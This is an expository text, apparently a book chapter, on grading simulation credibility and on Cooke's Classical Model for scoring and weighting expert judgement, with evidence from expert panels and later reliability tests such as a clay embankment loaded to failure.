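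### Grading the credibility of a simulation

After the accident, NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, to make such weaknesses visible to decision-makers. It issued the standard in 2008 and revision B in 2024. Analysts grade a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors and report the grades with the result. The factors include verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the program's output with experiments. Others cover the origin of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty, the robustness of the result and the simulation's past use.

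Sandia National Laboratories published a similar scheme, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, in 2007. It has six elements: the detail of the geometry, the quality of the physics, the correctness of the code, the numerical error in the particular calculation, validation, and the analysis of uncertainty. Each gets a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the work rests on individual judgement with little or no formal assessment, and at level 3 it has been thoroughly assessed, with independent review.

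These grades describe the work that people have done on a simulation, not how far its output is from reality. A simulation with high grades can be badly wrong if it omits an important process that was absent from the experiments, and a rough formula with low grades can happen to be accurate. The grades also have no units, so an analyst cannot convert a 3 for validation into a standard deviation for $\delta$ or use it to calculate a failure probability.

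A grade also applies only to a particular use. Crater could have received a respectable validation grade for pieces of ice smaller than 3 cubic inches, because engineers had compared it with several series of tests and it erred on the safe side. It would have deserved the lowest grade for a 1,200-cubic-inch block of foam. A low grade beside the words "no safety-of-flight issue" might have prompted the mission's leaders to ask more questions, but only if someone had regraded Crater for the new use in the few days available.

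## Scoring and weighting experts by questions with known answers

Elicitation makes the experts' reasons visible but does not show whether their numbers are accurate. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed that analysts also ask each expert some questions to which the analysts know the answers, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Cooke called the method the Classical Model because it scores experts with a classical hypothesis test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe uses in volcanology, public health, aeronautics and investment banking.

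### What the experts answer

Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer, such as the pressure at which a new valve will leak. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will learn them before the study ends. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question of both kinds. An engineer who gives 40, 55 and 90 bar for the valve thinks there is a 5% chance that it will leak below 40 bar, a 50% chance that it will leak below 55 bar, and a 5% chance that it will hold beyond 90 bar.

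The three percentiles divide the scale into four ranges, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability. The analyst spreads each share evenly over its range. To close the two outer ranges, the analyst finds the lowest and highest values among all the experts' answers and the true answer, if known, and extends that span by 10% at each end. The result looks like a row of blocks, but it matches all three of the expert's percentiles, which the gamma curves in the Delphi example could not do.

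### Statistical accuracy

If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentiles, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, and so on. The analyst counts the shares $s_1$ to $s_4$ that actually fell in the four ranges and compares them with the expected shares $p=(0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$ by their relative information:

$$I(s,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

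This is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty range contributes nothing to the sum. With $N$ questions, $2N\,I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, provided that the expert's probabilities are correct and the questions are independent. (Related questions break the second condition, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows.) The statistical accuracy score is the p-value:

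$$A=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\,I(s,p)\right)$$

The score is the chance that a perfectly accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near one means the answers fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near zero means bad luck is not a believable explanation for the poor fit.

Suppose that three experts answer ten calibration questions. For expert A, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four ranges. Then

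$$I = 2(0.1)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}+2(0.4)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45}=0.044,\qquad 2N\,I=0.89,\qquad A=0.83$$

No expert can score higher than this on ten questions, because a perfect score would need half an answer in each outer range. Expert B is overconfident, and the four ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 answers. This gives $I$ = 0.751, $2N\,I$ = 15.0 and a score of 0.0018. If B had the same shares over twenty questions, the score would be about one in a million, because such a pattern is less likely to arise by chance over more questions.

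Colson and Cooke give a simpler check on such results, counting the answers that fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. With ten questions, an accurate expert should expect one. Such an expert would have three or more by chance 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time, and Expert B has six.

Expert C gives very wide ranges. All ten answers fall inside them, five on each side of the medians, and the score is 0.55. An accurate expert has a 35% chance of having all ten answers fall inside the ranges, so ten questions cannot show that an expert's ranges are much too wide.

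*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the score also penalises an expert whose central estimate is exactly right every time. All ten answers then count as lying between the 5th and 50th percentiles, and the formula gives 0.0012, which is worse than B's score. This happens because the test checks whether the true answers look like random draws from the expert's distributions, and random draws do not all land on the median. Exact hits are rare for a quantity such as a pressure but quite possible for a count, such as the number of pumps that failed last year.

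### Informativeness

The second score measures how much an expert's distribution differs from an even spread over the whole span. If range $k$ takes up a fraction $r_k$ of the span, the score for one question is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the expert's informativeness is the average over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, although they cover three times the distance, because they pack nearly half the probability between 15 and 17.

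The true answers barely affect the informativeness score, so an expert can raise it just by giving overconfidently narrow ranges. Because the score is logarithmic, making every range ten times narrower adds only about 2. The score also depends on the spread of the other experts' answers, which set the span, so analysts cannot compare informativeness between panels.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores if the statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off $\alpha$, and zero otherwise. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions with these weights.

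To continue the example, assume that all the questions ask for percentages, and that A typically gives percentiles like 30, 50 and 70, B like 45, 50 and 55, and C like 20, 50 and 80. Without a cut-off, the weights are:

| Expert | Answers in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 78% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.5% |
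| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.125 | 21% |

B is by far the most informative of the three experts but gets almost no weight. To match A's weight, B would need an informativeness of about 250. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) found none above 3.81 among 322 experts in earlier studies.

Suppose the target question is what percentage of a new type of seal will survive a pressure surge. A and C give their usual percentiles, but B says 10, 12 and 14. With equal weights, the chance that fewer than 20% of the seals survive is 35%, nearly all of it due to B. With the weights in the table, it is 4%.

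Cooke included the cut-off to make the scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that experts can expect their best score only by stating what they really believe. He proved that the product has this property in the long run if there is a cut-off, but his proof does not determine what the cut-off should be. Analysts therefore try each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off, score the resulting combined distribution on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the highest product. The proof applies to large numbers of questions, so it does not guarantee that honest answers will earn the best expected score when there are only ten.

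This search often leaves few experts with any weight. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports a panel of eleven experts on an invasive fish near the Great Lakes, in which one expert received all the weight. That expert had a statistical accuracy of 0.76 and a product of 0.65. Another had a higher product, 0.68, but an accuracy of only 0.53. Because the cut-off applies only to accuracy, the analysts could not keep the second expert and drop the first.

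Hanea and Nane stress that a weight of zero does not mean an expert was useless. Every expert's answers help to set the span, and an excluded expert's knowledge is often already present in someone else's answers. They also warn against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges on ten questions, but four of the first expert's medians happen to equal the true answers, and the scores are 0.39 and 0.83. They regard both scores as good, but weights are proportional to scores, so the second expert would still count for about twice as much.

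Analysts can also use item weights, which are based on an expert's informativeness on each question instead of their average informativeness. This gives an accurate expert less influence on a question where they give a wide range because they know less about it.

### Averaging distributions or percentiles

Averaging the experts' percentiles can produce nonsense, although it looks simpler than averaging their distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a quantity is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The lower limits average 5 and the upper limits average 6, so the combined 90% range is 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be.

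If the analyst averages the distributions with equal weights, the 90% range runs from about 0.05 to 10.95, with nearly all the probability near the two ends. The chance that the answer lies between 5 and 6 is about 0.5%. The reader can see from this distribution that the experts disagree and that at least one is badly wrong.

Averaged percentiles also depend on the unit. If one engineer's median failure rate for a pump is 0.001 a year and another's is 0.1, the average is 0.05. If they had given the average time between failures instead, their medians would be 1,000 years and 10 years. These average 505 years, or a rate of 0.002 a year, which is 25 times lower. Averaging the two distributions gives the same result in either unit.

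Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, defend averaging experts' percentiles. They show that this gives the same mean as averaging the experts' distributions, but always a lower variance. Taylor and Meng note that averaging distributions tends to spread the result out too much. If several experts have sensible ranges and differ only by small errors in opposite directions, averaging their percentiles cancels the errors, while averaging their distributions adds the disagreement to the uncertainty. The argument is persuasive for economic forecasts, which Lichtendahl and colleagues used as their test and where forecasters share most of their data. For a one-off engineering system, two experts may be far apart because they imagine different failure modes, and averaging their percentiles then describes neither view.

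### Equal weights and Bayesian models

Equal weights need no calibration questions, which can be the hardest part of a study to write. They do not depend on ten answers that may be right or wrong by luck, and no expert has to be told that their opinion was given no weight. The disadvantage is that expert B gets a third of the weight in the estimates for the seals. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do as well as performance weights for central estimates, but they prefer performance weights for the uncertainty.

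Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of each other correlated with years of experience and publications but not with accuracy. This is evidence against the suggestion that experts should weight each other because they know each other's work.

Bayesian models are a response to an objection to averaging itself. As with the 40 prototypes, averaging does not increase confidence when separate pieces of evidence agree. If ten engineers all put a failure probability within a factor of ten of 1 in 10,000, their average has the same range, even if each worked from different data.

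In a Bayesian model, the analyst treats each expert's statement as a measurement from an imperfect instrument. The likelihood is then the probability that the expert would make this statement if the unknown quantity had a particular value. Suppose that one expert puts a failure probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and that the analyst thinks each is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With a vague prior and normal errors on a logarithmic scale, the results all centre on 1 in 10,000, but their uncertainty differs:

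| Method | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, experts' errors independent | Factor of 5 |
| Bayesian, correlation of 0.8 between the errors | Factor of 9 |
| Equal average of the two distributions | Factor of 26 |

The first answer is right if the experts are independent. Engineers who trained on the same textbooks and studied the same accident reports seldom are, so the analyst has to supply the correlation. A panel of twelve has 66 pairs of experts, too many correlations to estimate from ten calibration questions. Colson and Cooke find Bayesian methods difficult to use in practice for such reasons. Bayesian methods suit an analyst with a long record of the experts' past errors, which engineers assessing a new system almost never have.

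Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024), in *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, combined expert judgement with measurements to estimate floods on the river Meuse. They scored seven experts and averaged their estimates using the Classical Model, then used the result as a prior and updated it with 30 to 70 years of measurements from each tributary. Using the measurements alone, they estimated that the flow exceeded once in 1,000 years at the Dutch border was between 4,000 and about 9,000 cubic metres per second. The experts' estimates narrowed this range, while the measurements determined the estimates for more frequent floods.

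### Finding calibration questions

A good calibration question requires an expert to reason about the answer rather than look it up or remember it. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that the results do not predict how the same experts perform in their own field. Analysts instead base questions on unpublished data, reports due shortly after the elicitation, and unusual subsets of existing records.

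Hanea and Nane rank the possibilities by whether the question concerns the target subject itself and whether the answer lies in the future. For a new model of pump, they might look like this:

| Type of question | Example for the pump | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, future | Number of leaks in a prototype test planned for next month | Best |
| Same subject, past | Unpublished warranty returns from the first units in service | Reasonable |
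| Neighbouring subject, future | Next quarter's failures of compressors from the same factory | Reasonable |
| Neighbouring subject, past | Old maintenance records of valves | Last resort |

The first two types are often missing for the systems that most need expert judgement. Biologists who had to assess a parasite in a new host species of oyster asked instead about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. An engineer can likewise ask about the same valve in another engine and a different valve in the same engine.

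Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen. The questions should have the same form as the target questions, because experts who are good at one kind of estimate may not be good at another. One or two specialists usually help write them and then cannot serve on the panel. The analyst also has to keep the answers out of the background reading.

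*Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, 2022) describes a study of dikes along the Rhine in which twelve experts answered ten calibration questions. The questions included the river's highest flow in the coming month, the wind speed exceeded about once a year at a weather station, the permeability of the soil under one stretch of dike, and how many of 29 Japanese dikes that overflowed in a typhoon had failed (the answer was ten). One expert misread two questions and noticed only after seeing the answers, so the analysts marked both as unanswered. That expert had the highest statistical accuracy on the panel, 0.66.

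Colson and Cooke add that the people who will use the result must believe that experts' performance on the questions with known answers indicates how well they will answer the target questions. Otherwise, these users will reject the weights, and they may be right to do so.

### Ordinary measurements and rare failures

In the dike study, the target questions were about the water level at which a dike would fail, for example through piping, in which water flowing underneath washes out the sand. The two experts with the highest statistical accuracy held 58% of the weight between them, and they also gave the widest ranges on the panel. One of them scored 0.64, the score the formula gives when, as with expert C, no answer falls outside the expert's ranges and the medians split the answers evenly.

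Caution that barely lowers an expert's score on calibration questions can greatly inflate the estimated probability of a rare failure. Moderate water levels are much more common than high ones, so even a small chance of failure at a moderate level can make up most of the total probability. If an expert gives a dike a 1% chance of failing at a level the river reaches every other year, that alone implies one failure every 200 years on average. For a typical stretch of dike, the two experts' answers implied a probability of failure by piping 10 to 100 times higher than the official model's, which many Dutch engineers already thought too high.

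The result depended heavily on the 1st percentiles of the experts' distributions. The experts had given only their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the calibration questions, so the scores did not measure how well they judged the part of the distribution that mattered most.

Rongen and colleagues also compared two ways of estimating the probability that at least one dike in the system fails in a year. When the experts directly estimated the river flow at which this would happen, the resulting probabilities ranged from 1 in 30 to 1 in 17,000 a year. When the analysts calculated it from the experts' estimates for individual dikes, some results exceeded one failure a year, which experience contradicts. For some experts the two results differed by a factor of about 100, and experts with high accuracy scores were not clearly more consistent than the others. Consistency was the only check available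 on the rare-event answers, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

In the Meuse study, the calibration questions were about floods that happen once in ten years, and the target questions were about floods that happen once in 1,000. Rongen and colleagues call the step from one to the other a crucial assumption, which they did not test because no river has been measured for long enough. Only two of the seven experts scored above 0.05. One expected the 1,000-year flood to be between 1.6 and 7 times the ten-year flood, depending on the tributary, and the other expected it to be twice as large on every tributary. Their scores are no basis for preferring either way of extrapolating.

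Asking more calibration questions would not solve this, because the number needed is impractical. Suppose that experts state limits that they believe the true value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. If they are right, there is a 99% chance that no true value will exceed its limit in ten calibration questions. If the real chance of exceeding each limit is ten times higher, there is still a 90% chance that none will. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that such limits fail no more than once in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent questions without a miss, the same as the number of failure-free tests needed to show a reliability of 0.999.

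## What the records of expert panels show about accuracy

Analysts who use the Classical Model have kept experts' answers from dozens of panels and the true answers to the calibration questions. These records show how often experts' 90% ranges contain the true answer on ordinary questions, and whether giving more weight to experts who score better improves the combined result.

### The Delft collection

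*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the first 45 panels, whose 521 experts gave about 67,000 probability distributions on subjects such as nuclear accidents, chemical plants, aerospace, volcanoes and banking. Each panel worked for a client who reviewed and accepted the results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 later studies with more uniform designs, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions.

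About three quarters of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. If all of them had stated accurate probabilities, only about 5%, or roughly 27 people instead of 400, would have scored so low.

Averaging the experts' judgements corrects much of their individual inaccuracy. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists accuracy scores for 33 of the later studies, and the equal-weight average scored below 0.05 in only one. The averages scored well because their ranges were wide, since an average keeps the experts' disagreements. Their mean informativeness was about 0.5, close to that of an expert whose 90% range covers two fifths of the scale.

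### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when Colson and Cooke scored both on the calibration questions used to set the performance weights. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, such comparisons favour the Classical Model because they reuse the questions and judge the result by the method's own score.

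Cross-validation avoids scoring the weights on the same questions used to set them. The analyst uses 80% of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and scores the combined distributions on the rest. In a study with ten questions, the analyst sets the weights with eight, tests them on the other two, and averages the scores over all 45 ways of choosing the two. Colson and Cooke settled on 80% because the weights vary widely when they are based on fewer questions. Below about 70%, the weights did not consistently favour the more accurate experts.

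On this test, performance weights had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about twice in ten million tries. The score for performance weights was typically 1.63 times the score for the other method.

The advantage of performance weights over equal weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. Their mean statistical accuracy on the new questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, but they were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide.

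If misses fall equally above and below the ranges, a source whose 90% ranges contain 90% of the true answers has an average accuracy score of about 0.56 on two test questions, and one whose ranges contain only 75% averages about 0.44. The performance-weighted ranges therefore probably missed closer to a quarter of the answers than a tenth, though this estimate is rough because larger studies had more than two test questions. The combined score lets a doubling of informativeness make up for a halving of accuracy. A forecaster may accept that trade, but an engineer who uses the upper end of the range as a safety margin has reason not to.

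The benefit also depends on the panel. The typical ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert had an accuracy above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others. In the San Diego study, performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.36 on the questions used to set the performance weights, but on new questions performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights. In a study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of these questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method of weighting but does not validate any particular set of weights.

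### Central estimates

Neither score rewards an expert for a median close to the truth, so how close the medians are is a partly independent check. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. The simplest, averaging the experts' medians, typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equal-weight distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted one.

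Cooke and colleagues describe the second ratio as a 65% reduction in error, but dividing errors by 1.65 makes them about 39% smaller. The equal-weight distribution alone reduces error by 32%. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about 12%, and this comparison favours them because it uses the same questions that set the weights. Most of the gain therefore comes from asking experts for full distributions and averaging those. In one panel on food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

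### Whether experts differ by more than luck

An expert may do well on ten questions by chance, in which case the weights reward only luck. To test for this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the panel's answers to each question at random among imaginary experts, then scored these experts as they had the real ones. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. Shuffling scatters the answers of an expert who is good throughout, so no imaginary expert does consistently well. If only luck separates the real experts, their scores should look like those of any shuffled panel.

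Luck usually did not explain the results. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions, and luck would produce this in two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may still be the explanation in about a fifth of the studies.

This is strong evidence that the differences between experts are more than noise in single answers. The evidence is stronger for the worst scores than for the best, so it supports removing consistently bad assessors more than trusting the top scorer. It also covers only the calibration questions. An expert who misjudged one factor behind several related questions would be consistently wrong on them, and this would show up in the test as a lasting difference even if the factor had nothing to do with the target questions.

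Showing that differences between experts are not just luck does not show that performance weights are better than equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts can differ even when there are too few questions to show which of them is best. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some accurate and some not, with 20 calibration questions, and measured how far the combined percentiles fell from the true answers to new questions. The standard performance weights, which use an optimised cut-off, did between 6% better and 1% worse than equal weights. Performance weights without a cut-off did 16% to 19% better. The cut-off lost most of this benefit because it put nearly all the weight on one or two experts.

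### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to test the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none in a later analysis of 40. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, concluded that the method's superiority "can no longer be claimed" and questioned whether calibration questions are worth the effort.

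Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* with a different test. Thirteen studies had enough questions to split in half, and each half was used to set the weights for the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the figure for 21 or more, and for 20 or more it is 0.0047. Two of the 20 came from a panel on radioactive material in soil, where both methods had an accuracy of 0.001 or less and neither result was usable.

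Cooke also argued that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says that it lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally badly, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50% heads, which matches the record. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast rises to 68% heads, which gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. A missing head also gets 32%, so the method scores poorly on every omitted toss even though its forecast from the full record is perfect.

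The objection is sound, and the effect is greatest when the experts are about equally good. Some of this bias probably remains when the analyst leaves out 20% of the questions, so it would have counted against performance weights in the 49 studies too. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against the standard software, and that some of their figures differ widely from the published ones.

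Cooke took part in most of the favourable analyses, so results from other groups are useful. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the method to experts' answers to 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They found that performance weights can improve the combined judgement but that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". They consider calibration questions most useful for checking whichever combination the analyst uses.

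### Experts who make the same mistakes

Most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume that the experts are independent, as Wilson (2017) notes in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*. Hartley and French drop this assumption in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*. Their model groups similar experts into clusters, so that those who think alike are not counted as separate sources of evidence, and uses the calibration questions to correct the experts' biases.

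Dependence between experts does less harm to an average than to a Bayesian formula that ignores it, but no set of weights can help if the whole panel makes the same error. In the soil study, with four experts and 31 calibration questions, the best expert, the equal-weight average and the performance-weighted average all had an accuracy of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. A misunderstanding shared by all four experts would also explain it.

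### Calibration questions that share a cause

Calibration questions can depend on each other too. Analysts often ask for the same quantity in several regions or years, because such questions are relevant and easy to find. If one unexpected event raises all these quantities, the true answers all fall high in every expert's ranges. The scoring formula then treats the effects of that one event as several independent surprises.

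Calleo simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right and recorded how many scored below 0.05. A sound test would fail about 5% of them.

| Calibration questions | Accurate experts who fail, independent questions | Accurate experts who fail, strongly related questions | Independent questions that the related ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10 |
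| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 13 |

Adding related questions makes the problem worse, because the confidence the formula gives grows with the number of questions even though related questions add little information. The 68% figure is for 100 questions, though, and real panels typically have about ten.

Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of questions in the formula with the equivalent number of independent questions. In the previous section's ten-question example, overconfident expert B had an accuracy of 0.0018 and a weight of 0.5%. If those ten questions are equivalent to six independent ones, B's accuracy rises to 0.029 and B's weight to about 7%. More complex corrections cut the worst failure rate in the table from 68% to about 9%.

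Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies. With the standard formula, 75% score below 0.05. The share drops to 61% if the questions are equivalent to two thirds as many independent ones, and to 53% if they are equivalent to half as many. The two thirds and the half are assumptions, because most of the studies do not record how their questions are related. Calleo could estimate the dependence in three social science studies, where 21, 18 and 20 questions were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. The estimates depend on how the analyst describes the relations between questions, and it is impossible to tell from a single set of true answers whether a common surprise or a common bias moved them.

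Even on the most generous of these assumptions, half of the experts fail, so the finding that experts are usually overconfident still holds. The weights given to individual experts are less robust. If the effective number of questions is half the actual number, more than 5% of the weight shifts between experts in 44% of the studies, and a different expert receives the most weight in 9%. Correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and in most cases made them slightly worse, because the experts whom the standard formula penalised too harshly were mostly bad ones.

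The finding also weakens the cross-validation results. When an analyst splits related questions at random, the same surprise affects both the questions used to set the weights and those used to test them. An expert who happened to anticipate that surprise gets a high weight and then does well on the test questions, so the weight appears justified. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. The 49-study analysis used every possible split, so its 42 wins may partly reflect this effect, and nobody knows whether it outweighs the opposite bias in the coin example.

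### Panels on engineering systems

Several of the early Delft panels assessed the kind of equipment that reliability engineers deal with. These are their scores on the questions that also set the weights:

| Panel | Calibration questions | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Informativeness, performance weights | Informativeness, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking flanges | 8 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
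| Cranes | 11 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Propulsion | 13 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| Composite materials | 12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Gas-pipe corrosion | 11 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 2.76 | 1.30 |
| Movable flood barriers | 14 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Dike rings | 47 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dams | 11 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.25 | 0.64 |

Weighting the experts equally gave tolerable accuracy in most of these panels, and weighting them by performance gave narrower ranges in all but one. Relying on the best expert alone would have been risky, because in the panels on cranes, composite materials, flood barriers and dams, the expert with the highest combined score had an accuracy below 0.05.

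Two engineering panels had enough questions to split in half for Cooke's test. For the dike ring panel, performance weights scored 0.40 and 0.05 for accuracy on the two halves, while equal weights scored 0.025 on both. However, several questions concerned measurements from the same stations, and Cooke apparently divided these between the halves, a kind of split Calleo warns against. For a panel on space debris, performance weights were less accurate than equal weights on both halves, scoring 0.43 and 0.35 against 0.75 and 0.68.

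All of these scores are for calibration questions, because analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions. One exception is a panel of five property specialists, who answered 16 questions about published office rents in Dutch cities and then forecast the rents of an investment firm's own buildings. The firm's actual rents were available a year later. Cooke's test with halves included this panel, and the figures for the first half match those for the 16 published rents, so the second half should be the firm's rents. For that half, performance weights scored 0.35 for accuracy and 0.67 for informativeness, while equal weights scored 0.18 and 0.17.

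That is a success on target questions, but it comes from one panel, and office rents are much more like the published index than a dam failure is like any calibration question. Few questions in the collection are about whether a complete system failed, and none of the scores tests the extreme percentiles that estimates of rare failures depend on.

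## Reliability estimates compared with later tests and service records

Analysts can occasionally check a reliability estimate because someone later loads the structure until it fails or flies the vehicle more than a hundred times.

### An embankment loaded until it failed

In a 1976 study, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven "internationally known" geotechnical engineers how high an embankment would have to be for the clay beneath it to give way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that none of the seven ranges contained it.

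If the engineers' 50% ranges had been accurate and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But the engineers were all predicting the behaviour of the same ground, so one unexpected property of the clay could explain all seven misses. In the extreme case, where the errors were entirely shared, seven accurate 50% ranges would all miss together half the time. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the individual engineers than it looks. The narrow ranges would still have misled anyone relying on the panel, although an average of the seven distributions might have done better.

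The conditions were good for such a test because the embankment was full-sized, so nobody had to extrapolate from a small model, and researchers made most of their predictions of its movement before the loading began. *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay* probably describes the same structure, a 40-foot embankment that had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the state's public works department planned to load one stretch of it to complete failure in the summer of 1974.

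Other evidence suggests that chance alone does not explain the narrow ranges. Slovic and colleagues cite experiments in which many groups of people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. They also show published estimates of the electron's mass whose error bars missed the true value, so careful measurement does not remove the problem.

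In *2021 Terzaghi Lecture*, a review of risk analysis for dams, levees and similar works, Baecher (2023) separates two kinds of error in soil data. Random differences between tests partly average out over the large volume of soil that carries a load, but errors in converting a test reading into a soil strength do not, and they do not appear in the scatter of the data. An engineer who judges uncertainty by the scatter will therefore miss errors that can make every prediction for a site wrong in the same direction.

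Scatter can also make a structure look much less reliable than it is. Test results for soil often vary by 30% or more around their average. Suppose that an embankment's average strength is 1.5 times the load, and that its true strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The chance that the strength is below the load is then about 13%. Baecher points out that geotechnical failures are rarer than such figures imply. Part of the scatter must come from the tests instead of the soil. If the true standard deviation is only 15%, the failure probability in this example drops to 1.3%. Engineers could use the service record to correct the pessimistic estimate only because they have built a great many embankments.

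Simulations can also be tested blind. In 2012 Sandia National Laboratories invited researchers to predict how a crack would start and spread in a metal specimen of an unfamiliar shape. The specimen was a small piece of common alloy, tested in a laboratory without the complications of service. Thirteen teams made predictions without seeing the experimental results, using methods that ranged from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations. Their predictions varied widely. The organisers concluded that some methods had done better than others but that predicting how ductile metal tears was still difficult.

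### Failure modes that nobody listed

The embankment engineers knew which failure they were predicting, but in a complex system the analysis may omit the failure that eventually happens. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on how well people notice such omissions. The researchers gave professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each branch would cause.

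Thirteen mechanics who saw the full fault tree attributed 44% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system, mischief or "all other problems". Another 16 saw a tree without the first three of these branches, so they should have assigned the whole 44% to "all other problems". They assigned it 21.5%. These mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, but they left out about half of the 44% because those branches were not on the diagram. Students did almost the same.

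The experiment compared two groups of mechanics with each other and did not compare either group's judgements with records of actual breakdowns. The same error has occurred in service, however. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the engineers had not kept their electrical cables apart. This was a common-cause failure of the kind that the Reactor Safety Study's team could not quantify.

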